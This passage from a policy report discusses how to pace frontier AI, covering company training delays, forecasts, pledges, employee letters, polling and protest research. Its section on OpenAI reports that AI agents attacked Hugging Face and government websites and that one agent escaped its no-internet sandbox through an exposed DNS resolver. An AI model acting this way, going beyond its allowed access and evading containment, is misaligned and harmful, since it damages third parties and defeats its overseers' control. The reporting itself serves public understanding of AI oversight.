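The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The figure comes from a computer model in which a developer improves its AI by using more computing power and finding better methods. The developer's existing AI helps find those methods, so research speeds up as the AI improves. The forecasters can change one thing, such as the date of a training run, and see how much later the AI reaches a given level of ability. Because they are unsure about many of the inputs, they use a range of values and report the middle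 result.

The six-week delay to the new model sets Anthropic back by a few days, mainly because research continues. Its staff still have their chips and their best existing model, and they can use the time to prepare a better training run for January. They lose the extra help that the new model would have given them in those six weeks. Suppose the new model would have made research 7 percent faster. By a rough calculation, much simpler than the project's own, going without it for 42 days would then set research back by about three days. The loss would be larger if the new model were much better at research than the old one, and it would approach six weeks if Anthropic stopped its research altogether. Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the delay.

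The 14-day wait has a larger effect in these forecasts, as long as Anthropic keeps it. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's forecasting model and found a delay of 37 days before superintelligence. The delays accumulate because the wait applies to each new AI model. The two analyses agree, as expected, because both use the same forecasting model.

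Häggström (2026) was scornful in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposed that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, might follow once AI was improving itself. With a 14-day wait for each, the total would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is lower, partly because researchers keep working during each wait with a model that is only slightly worse.

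Forecasts of this kind estimate the length of the delay without considering how the company uses the time. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its models' parameters much harder to steal, the delay could be worth more than two or three days to a country worried about theft. That depends on results Anthropic has not yet reported.

### OpenAI's two stops, and its earlier promises

OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It paused training for two weeks from late July, though ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) describes the pause as covering only some of its training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced better security and monitoring, but the new security failed after about a month. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that on 20 September an agent without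 permission to use the internet found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The agent used a DNS resolver, the service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, which OpenAI had left accessible to it.

OpenAI disclosed the escape five days later and again stopped training its most advanced models until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. On 23 October it said training had resumed, with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

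Together the two stops lasted about six weeks, roughly as long as Anthropic's planned delay. The second stop probably slowed research more per day than Anthropic's delay did. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models" had stopped. Inference means running a trained model, so OpenAI's researchers lost the use of their best AI, whereas Anthropic's kept theirs. This is evidence that a frontier company can stop quickly when it believes it must. It is weaker evidence that internal safety work slows development, because OpenAI stopped only after its agents had attacked other companies and government websites, and it started again once it had dealt with that particular weakness.

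OpenAI also had written rules in its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, which ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. A revision in April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it changed its own rules ten months later. OpenAI made a more easily checked promise in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, after both of its leaders had resigned.

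Google DeepMind's record is harder to judge. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 said the company would pause development or release, or take other precautions, if a model approached a dangerous level of ability before the safeguards were ready. The company could therefore take other precautions instead of pausing. Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a pause under this rule, and outsiders cannot tell whether the conditions for one ever arose. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

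At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all three companies and 13 others also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below certain thresholds. Each company was to set its own thresholds, so it is very difficult to show that any of them has broken the promise.

The newest idea is a limit that several companies would adopt together. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing it partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve, which developers rarely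 share. He also warned about relying on the measure, because it does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a limit on pre-training perplexity better than nothing but worse than the alternatives. They also think companies could cheat, for example with a model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. So far, Pachocki and Kaplan have exchanged data and suggestions, but neither of their companies has committed to a number.

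### What employees asked for, and what critics said

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which later reached 1,386 signatures, AI industry employees wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They thought the world might need "the option to buy time" and did not yet have the tools to use it. They asked the US government to support international work on those tools, but did not call on anyone to slow down.

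The signers also included people from outside safety teams. DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform*, noted the names of OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist and a few of Anthropic's co-founders, though no chief executives. These people have real influence over what their companies train, so their appeal to the government supports the campaigners' claim that the pressure has to come from outside. It also shows that employees can supply some of that pressure themselves. Within two months, the heads of the largest developers had endorsed a slower pace, and Amodei had used the letter's title for his essay.

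On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its central complaint, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the promise Anthropic withdrew in February. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, and the Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so the list shows wide distrust of Anthropic rather than wide support for a pause.

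The complaint fairly describes what Anthropic does. Amodei answers that somebody will build the technology and that the world is better off if a careful company is among the leaders. The statement could not show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, and that would have been hard to argue when OpenAI's agents had just been in the news.

### The case for staying inside

Safety staff can be useful without delaying anything. Most of them spend their time making models harder to misuse, testing for deception or watching what AI agents do. This work is worthwhile if it makes a model somewhat less dangerous, even if the release date stays the same.

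Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, argues in his 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside* that a few concerned employees can be useful even at an irresponsible company. He imagines a company in a hurry, where about ten employees care about the danger of misaligned AI but the leaders care little. The employees cannot hold up a release or impose burdensome rules on their colleagues. But they can gather evidence that might change the leaders' minds, set up easily implemented safeguards against a model that tries to escape, and do alignment research with whatever resources the company allows them. The case for having such employees may even be stronger at an irresponsible company, since it would have done none of this by itself.

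Company insiders also have information that legislators need. Kaplan's loss curve came from inside a company, and METR based its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration on internal data and interviews with staff. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some involving government websites in the United States and Australia. A public movement could not have discovered most of this. But companies control what they disclose. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission that even in risk reports hundreds of pages long, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

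When a company hides something, an employee may be the only person able to reveal it. In 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, is an example for both sides of the debate over quitting, because he learned about the agreements by working at OpenAI but could speak freely only after leaving and accepting that he might lose the money. He later founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the estimate of two to three days.

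The main benefit of worried employees staying at a company may be that they are there in a crisis. In September OpenAI had people who understood the escape, could explain it in public and knew what had to stop. If everyone worried about such events had already resigned, the company might have responded more slowly or disclosed less. Their presence did not guarantee safety, since the same staff had failed to prevent two escapes in three months.

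Amodei makes the larger claim that one careful company can improve the others, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives recruitment as an example. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such refusals, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since the relevant researchers number only a few thousand and can choose where to work. But the claim depends on the word of the chief executive whose strategy it defends, and the February decision suggests that the approach works better for practices that require little sacrifice than for a promise to stop.

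Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by competing to have the best model, Anthropic pushes other companies toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He thinks that even Anthropic's own practices are badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could keep much of its influence while moving more slowly. Probably the most important disagreement between Amodei and his critics is over how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling six months behind, and neither side has offered an estimate.

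Safety research can also speed up AI development more directly. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them motivated by safety, showed how to train AI using people's judgments of which behavior was better. The technique later helped turn raw language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use. Campaigners therefore doubt that making AI more obedient will ever slow its development. The objection applies less to the work of Shlegeris's ten people, because a monitor that catches an escaping agent adds little to what the company can sell.

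### Whether outside pressure made the difference

Anthropic loosened its promises in February 2026, when the federal government showed little interest in regulating AI, and tightened its practice in November, after a year of mounting public alarm. Amodei says two events changed his mind, the acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, although campaigners could reasonably see their own influence in the timing.

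His account may be accurate, but a chief executive has good reasons not to credit critics. The attack frightened people in the industry, and it would also have added to public pressure, which ABC News reported had increased because of examples of AI evading instructions. Separating these effects would require a frontier company that had seen the same incidents without facing the same public pressure, and there isn't one.

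The dates also do little to show whether the criticism caused the delay. The statement against Anthropic came out on 18 November, and Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. But the delay ran from November, and Amodei wrote only that the company had decided on it "recently". Anthropic may have made the decision before the statement, in which case the criticism affected at most when and how the company announced it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and expected stricter laws, so a reputation for caution may have been useful to it. Concern about its models and concern for its image could both have contributed to the delay.

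It is equally hard to know what OpenAI would have done without safety staff. It might have restarted training sooner in August or never discovered the September escape. Or it might have acted the same way, because agents that attack government websites are a legal and commercial problem for any company. Outside pressure may also give internal staff their authority, because a safety researcher who asks for a two-week stop is more likely to get it when the company is already in the headlines.

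Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle some of this by establishing when the company had planned to begin the delayed run, who asked for the change and what reasons they gave at the time. They could also report in January whether the company had met its new standard before it started training, or started only because the date had arrived.

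## What surveys show about public support for slowing AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and they prefer slower, safer development to faster development by a wide margin. Far fewer want development to stop, and very few rank AI among the issues that matter most to them.

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent found it too slow. Among Democrats, 76 percent said it was too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, which accounts for chance in who was interviewed but not for the effect of question wording.

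In a February survey published in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Only 19 percent called the pace about right, while 16 percent said they were not sure, which Pew accepted as an answer. Undecided people probably account for some of the "about right" answers in other polls, but the majority for "too fast" does not seem to depend on them.

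### How worried people are

Answers to questions about danger vary much more. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those surveyed, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. The words "could potentially" make it easy to express some concern, even for someone who thinks the danger is remote.

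In Politico's poll the same month, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Other headlines used stronger language. Common Dreams wrote of "fear" in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore (2026) used the still stronger "terrified" in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

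Far fewer people, 27 percent, said AI was likely to make humanity extinct when the online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The share of Americans worried about human survival is therefore about a quarter or nearly three-quarters, depending on the question.

General attitudes toward AI are clearer. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys conducted from March to October 2026 by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. Each found more Americans negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than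 concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 55 percent said AI would do more harm than good, and 34 percent said it would do more good than harm. The two questions differ in other ways, but the middle answer seems to attract mainly people who would otherwise lean positive.

Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, and left out the many online polls whose panels anyone can join. In one of these opt-in polls, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed. YouGov and many advocacy groups use opt-in panels. Pollsters weight the answers to match the population on traits such as age and education, but weighting cannot remove people who click through without reading, so small differences between these polls mean little.

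Concern about AI has become more politically divided. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. In September, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Most Republicans still think AI is moving too fast, so a bill to slow it could attract support from both parties. But the trend supports the worry that AI could become a partisan fight, which some people gave as one reason to avoid a mass movement.

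The American public is also unusual. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. A global treaty to slow AI would need support from governments whose voters may see much less reason for one than Americans do.

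### Slower or stopped

Quinnipiac's September poll offered four statements about what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 percent chose slowing down. More than three-quarters therefore wanted development slowed or stopped, but most of them preferred slowing it. The headline finding in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from a poll published twelve days earlier, was also that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

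A ban on superintelligence appears more popular than stopping AI development. The Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for such a ban, found in its own polling that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the institute, say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the figure.

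The 64 percent and 30 percent figures don't necessarily conflict. Superintelligence sounds remote, while powerful AI sounds like something people already use, so people may feel they would lose nothing if superintelligence were banned. The safety condition also explains much of the support for a ban, because few people would want a company to build a superintelligence that it could not show to be safe. People who agree with that may not realize that the ban could last for decades or soon cover ordinary frontier training.

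The first polls on a six-month pause came in spring 2023, just after the open letter calling for one. YouGov found 58 to 61 percent in favor. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the question with its own sample and found 51 percent. Both organizations found majority support for a quite drastic measure, though a six-month pause is much easier to accept than an indefinite one.

Other polls from that period asked about slowing AI in general. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected several of them. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey with a poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* adds a January 2024 poll in which people read an argument for each side before answering.

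| Poll | Choice | For slowing or pausing | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 2023 | Slow down or speed up | 72% | 8% speed up |
| YouGov, spring 2023 | Six-month pause | 58–61% | |
| Data for Progress, 2023 | Agree with a message for or against slowing | 56% | 35% against |
| Rethink Priorities, spring 2023 | Six-month pause | 51% | |
| AIMS, 2023 | Too fast, fine or too slow | 49% | 30% fine, 2.5% too slow, 19% uncertain |
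| Verasight, January 2024 | Slow down or speed up, with reasons for each | 47% | 24% speed up, 29% neither |
| Public First, 2023 | Slow down, keep the same pace or accelerate | 33% | 39% same pace, 11% accelerate |

Support for slowing AI ranged from 33 to 72 percent in polls taken within about a year. The highest figure came from AIPI, which advocates a more cautious approach to AI. The lowest came from Public First, which let respondents say that the current pace was fine, and more of them chose that than slowing down. But in every poll that offered both options, more people chose slowing down than speeding up, usually by a wide margin.

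These polls also differed in their samples, so the table cannot show exactly how much of the range is due to wording. A split-sample test, in which the pollster randomly divides one group, gives each half a different version of the question and compares the answers, could isolate the effect of wording.

Wording probably does not explain the whole rise since then. The AIMS question resembled Pew's 2026 question, and both let people say they were unsure. In the AIMS survey, 49 percent thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 63 percent in Pew's. In 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, a GovAI survey found 41 percent in favor of developing AI and 22 percent against, according to AI Impacts.

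### What people would give up

People can easily agree that AI development should be slower, so it matters more what they would give up to slow it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. This wording presents a slower pace as a drawback, but most Americans say they want a slower pace anyway, so the result is little evidence of what they would give up.

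A better question in the same poll had respondents weigh safety against leadership in AI. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81 percent put safety above staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14 percent put innovation first. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 77 percent of the 2,123 adults in a May 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". The second result deserves less weight because the wording combines going slowly with getting it right, which hardly anyone would oppose.

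Opponents of a slowdown most often object that China might not slow down too. An AIPI poll that Time reported in 2024 offered voters two ways to use America's lead in AI. Half chose to impose safety limits and strict testing everywhere, so that no country could build a powerful system. Only 23 percent chose to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. But the first option assumes that America can restrain China as well as itself, so it leaves out the case where only America slows down.

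*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China an extremely or very important goal for the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control, although the poll did not ask people to choose between the two goals. If that ranking held up in a real campaign, warnings about China would be a weaker argument with voters than they are in Washington. But a campaign would include months of advertising about losing to China, which might change that ranking.

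Support for AI projects drops quickly when people are told what the projects would cost them. In a Politico poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent of respondents favored a new data center in their area, but only 23 percent did if it added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and 12 percent if it added $50. Support for a slowdown might drop just as quickly if people were told it would, for example, delay a new cancer drug by five years. Verasight came closest to testing this when it told respondents that faster AI would improve lives and make economies richer. Those benefits are general, though, and people would probably care more about losing a treatment for a disease they have.

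### How much it matters to them

People can hold an opinion without acting on it. Political scientists use the word "salience" for how much an issue affects what people do, such as how they vote. The eight in ten people who told AP-NORC that human control was important did not have to rank it against issues outside AI. They could also give every item on the list the highest rating, and protecting workers scored about as high as human control.

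When The Argument's poll asked voters to choose their two top issues, only 6 percent named AI. In the same poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25 percent of voters thought so but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and ranked AI as a top issue. They make up roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else who ranked AI that highly, and the difference may be due to rounding. Expecting extinction seems to have had almost no effect on how people ranked AI.

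Jain's headline says these voters don't care, but there are other explanations. Some may have answered the question about extinction carelessly. AI Impacts notes that between 6 and 22 percent of people in three earlier surveys agreed that AI was already smarter than humans, when few experts would have. Others may think extinction is a century away and worry more about immediate problems, such as a rent increase. Some may also care about AI but vote on other issues because they see no difference between the candidates on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans.

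The Argument's poll also came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before the heads of the big developers endorsed a slower pace in September. Those events may have made AI matter more to voters, and the votes cast in November are a better guide to that than any survey. The events do not seem to have changed general opinion much. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March. In a YouGov (2026) poll from early May, 71 percent thought AI was moving too fast, a higher share than AP-NORC found in September. That makes a large rise after July unlikely, but it isn't evidence of a fall, because the two pollsters used different samples.

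### Whether using AI makes people more worried

Americans have not become less worried about AI as more of them use it, which suggests that their worry doesn't come from unfamiliarity. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of American adults who use AI daily rose from 14 to 21 percent, and the share who had never used it fell from 51 to 38 percent. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.

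Pew's question may miss some change, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. Surveys by Bentley University and Gallup show more change. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then became less favorable in 2026, although use kept growing. Nearly four in ten adults now say AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share is nearly half.

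Young adults have soured on AI faster than older adults, but they are less eager to slow it down. In a YouGov poll conducted around the start of June, 28 percent of adults under 45 thought the pace of AI development was about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults. Perhaps many young adults dislike AI's effect on their job prospects but still want to use it. If so, they might prefer protection for workers to a limit on training.

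*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful about AI's future effects. This doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid, because wealthy countries also have more office jobs for AI to threaten and more news coverage of its risks. The surveys give little reason to expect that people will stop worrying as they get used to AI, but they also don't show that wider use will build support for a slowdown.

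### Whether voters know enough to judge

One objection to relying on public opinion is that people don't understand what they would be limiting. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people how much they felt they knew about AI. Thirty-four percent said just some, 19 percent said hardly anything, and only 14 percent said a great deal. These are people's own estimates, and a test would probably show that they know less. Hardly any voter could say whether 10^25 operations is a sensible threshold for a law on training.

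Campaigners such as Elmore reply that voters only need to set the goal. Most democratic regulation works this way. People who could not design a drug trial can still reasonably want medicines tested before pharmacies sell them.

Knowing more about AI would not obviously make people view it more favorably. Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, points out that familiarity with AI and hostility to it have grown at the same time. The title overstates this evidence, because the two trends could have separate causes. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share of people claiming to know a great deal or a good amount about AI was 47 percent in April 2025 and 45 percent in March 2026. Views of AI became more negative over those months, though people did not feel better informed.

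The public's goals do not clearly imply a limit on training. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. Someone in the first group might be satisfied with stricter control over who can use a model. Gallup found that 97 percent of Americans want rules for AI safety and 72 percent want independent experts to test it. But 54 percent thought the government should write the rules, and 53 percent thought companies should write them together. A law requiring testing before release could meet nearly all of these wishes without slowing frontier training.

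Leaving the details to the legislature also requires some confidence in it. Nearly two-thirds of Americans say the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. Yet in a Fox News poll, 63 percent of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate it properly. Americans trust AI companies even less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the people who lead them. This distrust helps explain why so many people want independent testers, and it supports the campaigners' view that voluntary restraint will not satisfy the public, though it gives less support to any particular law.

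A deliberative poll is the best way to find out what informed voters would want. Researchers question a random sample of the public, give participants balanced briefings and access to experts, let them discuss the subject in small groups, and then ask the same questions again. Meta and Stanford University ran one on AI in 2023 with about 1,500 people in four countries, but it mainly covered how chatbots should behave. A useful poll on training limits would have to explain what a training run is, tell participants that a limit might mean losing new medicines or letting China get ahead, and offer testing before release as an alternative. If most participants still chose the limit, it would be much harder to argue that the public wants a slowdown only because it has not thought about it.

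## Protests: what experiments show and what AI marches have done

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but few rank it among their most important issues. Campaigners hope protests can change that. It is hard to tell whether protests change anything, because people protest most where many of their neighbors already agree with them. If a county has a big rally and then votes heavily for the rally's cause, existing local opinion may explain both. The best studies avoid this problem by using something that affects a protest but is unrelated to local opinion, such as the weather or a researcher's random choice.

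### Rain on the Tea Party

On 15 April 2009, the deadline for US income tax returns, at least 440,000 people attended more than 500 rallies of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) compared counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with counties that had less, 2,758 in all. They adjusted for how often it rains in each county in April, and for population, income, unemployment, race and earlier election results, so that they were comparing similar counties, some of which happened to have bad weather.

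Rain cut protest attendance by 0.082 percent of a county's population, about half the average. In the House elections a year and a half later, the share of the population that voted Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in counties where it had not rained. The researchers estimate 12.6 extra Republican votes for each extra protester, roughly the ratio of those two figures, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21.

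The rallies seem to have worked mainly by starting local groups. Dry counties had about 13 percent more Tea Party organizers in 2010, and about twice as many people at the next year's rallies. Members of Congress from dry districts also voted more conservatively, by roughly one vote out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union scored in 2010. Madestam and colleagues found no sign that the rallies' influence faded over time. If politicians had only learned from the rallies what voters already thought, that influence should have faded as polls and letters gave them better information.

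They also checked that the rainy and dry counties had voted alike in 2008, and that rain on other dates did not produce effects as large. The estimate of votes per protester also assumes that rain affected the election only by keeping people at home. But rain may also have shortened the speeches or discouraged photographers, and the researchers acknowledge that it could have reduced news coverage directly. The claim that successful rallies won votes is therefore safer than the estimate of twelve votes per protester.

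This is encouraging for AI campaigners, but the Tea Party had advantages that they lack. Its supporters could vote for a Republican almost anywhere, whereas many voters see little difference between the parties on AI. It also held rallies in hundreds of towns on one day. Even if each AI protester added twelve votes, a march of 200 people would add only 2,400. The local groups would be more valuable, and a campaign that wanted them would probably do better with a small rally in each of fifty congressional districts than with one march past an AI company's office.

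### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

The Tea Party rallies were peaceful. A 2020 study by the political scientist Omar Wasow, reported in Stanford Social Innovation Review, examined how both nonviolent and violent Black-led protests of the 1960s and early 1970s affected county votes for president in 1964, 1968 and 1972. It treated a county as exposed if a protest had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before the election. In counties that were about 90 percent white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which the protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

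Wasow also had a natural experiment for violent protest. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, most of them within a week, and there was less unrest where it rained. Using that week's rainfall, he estimated that violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share in nearby white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points that November. Rainfall before the assassination, or later in April when the unrest was mostly over, had no clear relation to the vote. A simpler comparison of counties near and far from the violence put the loss at only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. His finding on peaceful protest is less certain because he had no similar experiment for it.

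He attributes the difference mainly to news coverage. Newspapers wrote about civil rights when police attacked peaceful marchers, and about riots and disorder when protesters were violent. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly. Only 6 percent of voters named AI among their top two issues in the summer of 2026, so a similar rise would transform the politics of AI. But it would have to come at the right time, because public attention may fade before a bill passes.

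Ryan Enos, another political scientist, warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying these results to the present, since racial attitudes have changed and the destruction in the 1960s was far greater. His research with two colleagues found that a riot in Los Angeles led some voters to support more liberal measures on education, so violence does not always turn voters against a cause. AI protests differ even more from civil rights protests. Civil rights protesters could show the country an injustice by sitting at a lunch counter that refused to serve them, but AI protesters have no equivalent, and there is little to photograph when a company politely ignores them.

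### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

Movements often contain a group that is more extreme than the rest, which researchers call a radical flank. Its effect on support for the moderate groups is called the radical flank effect. Support could rise because the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or fall if the public blames the whole movement.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Each participant read about one group, then about a second, moderate group whose description was always the same. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group had radical or moderate aims, and whether it used radical or moderate tactics. When the tactics were radical, the animal rights activists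 blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails on delivery trucks, and the climate activists damaged property and threw stones at the cars of oil company employees.

The table shows how people rated the moderate group, depending on what the first group had done. The two experiments used different scales.

| Rating of the moderate group | Animal rights: first group peaceful | Animal rights: first group radical | Climate: first group peaceful | Climate: first group radical |
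|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Identification with the group | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Willingness to act for it | Not measured | Not measured | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| How radical its tactics seemed | 2.28 | 2.15 | 19.1 | 14.9 |

Support for the moderate group rose slightly in both experiments, by about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The radical group lost several times as much support as the moderate group gained. Participants' views on climate policy and eating meat hardly changed.

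The most important result for AI is that the first group raised support for the moderate group only when it used radical tactics, not when it pursued radical aims peacefully. In the climate experiment, the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, which is about as drastic as any demand to stop AI. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US expects the demand for a pause to make licensing and monitoring look moderate. Simpson and colleagues did not test her claim directly, since they asked people about groups rather than competing policies. But their results give it little support, because PauseAI combines a radical demand with law-abiding tactics, and that combination did not raise support for the moderate group.

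The experiment also made a positive effect more likely than it would be in real life. People read about the two groups within minutes, which sharpened the contrast, and no politician or newspaper told them that the groups were the same. In another experiment, described in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, people who read about protesters blocking public transportation and damaging infrastructure became less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax. The moderate group in that study did not gain support.

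In most experiments, disruptive protest made activists unpopular, but the results differ on whether it also reduced support for their cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports six experiments, by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff, in which extreme protest made people identify less with causes ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which disruption hurt the activists' image but not support for climate action. All of these experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a description of a protest, and few measured behavior.

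### A week on the M25

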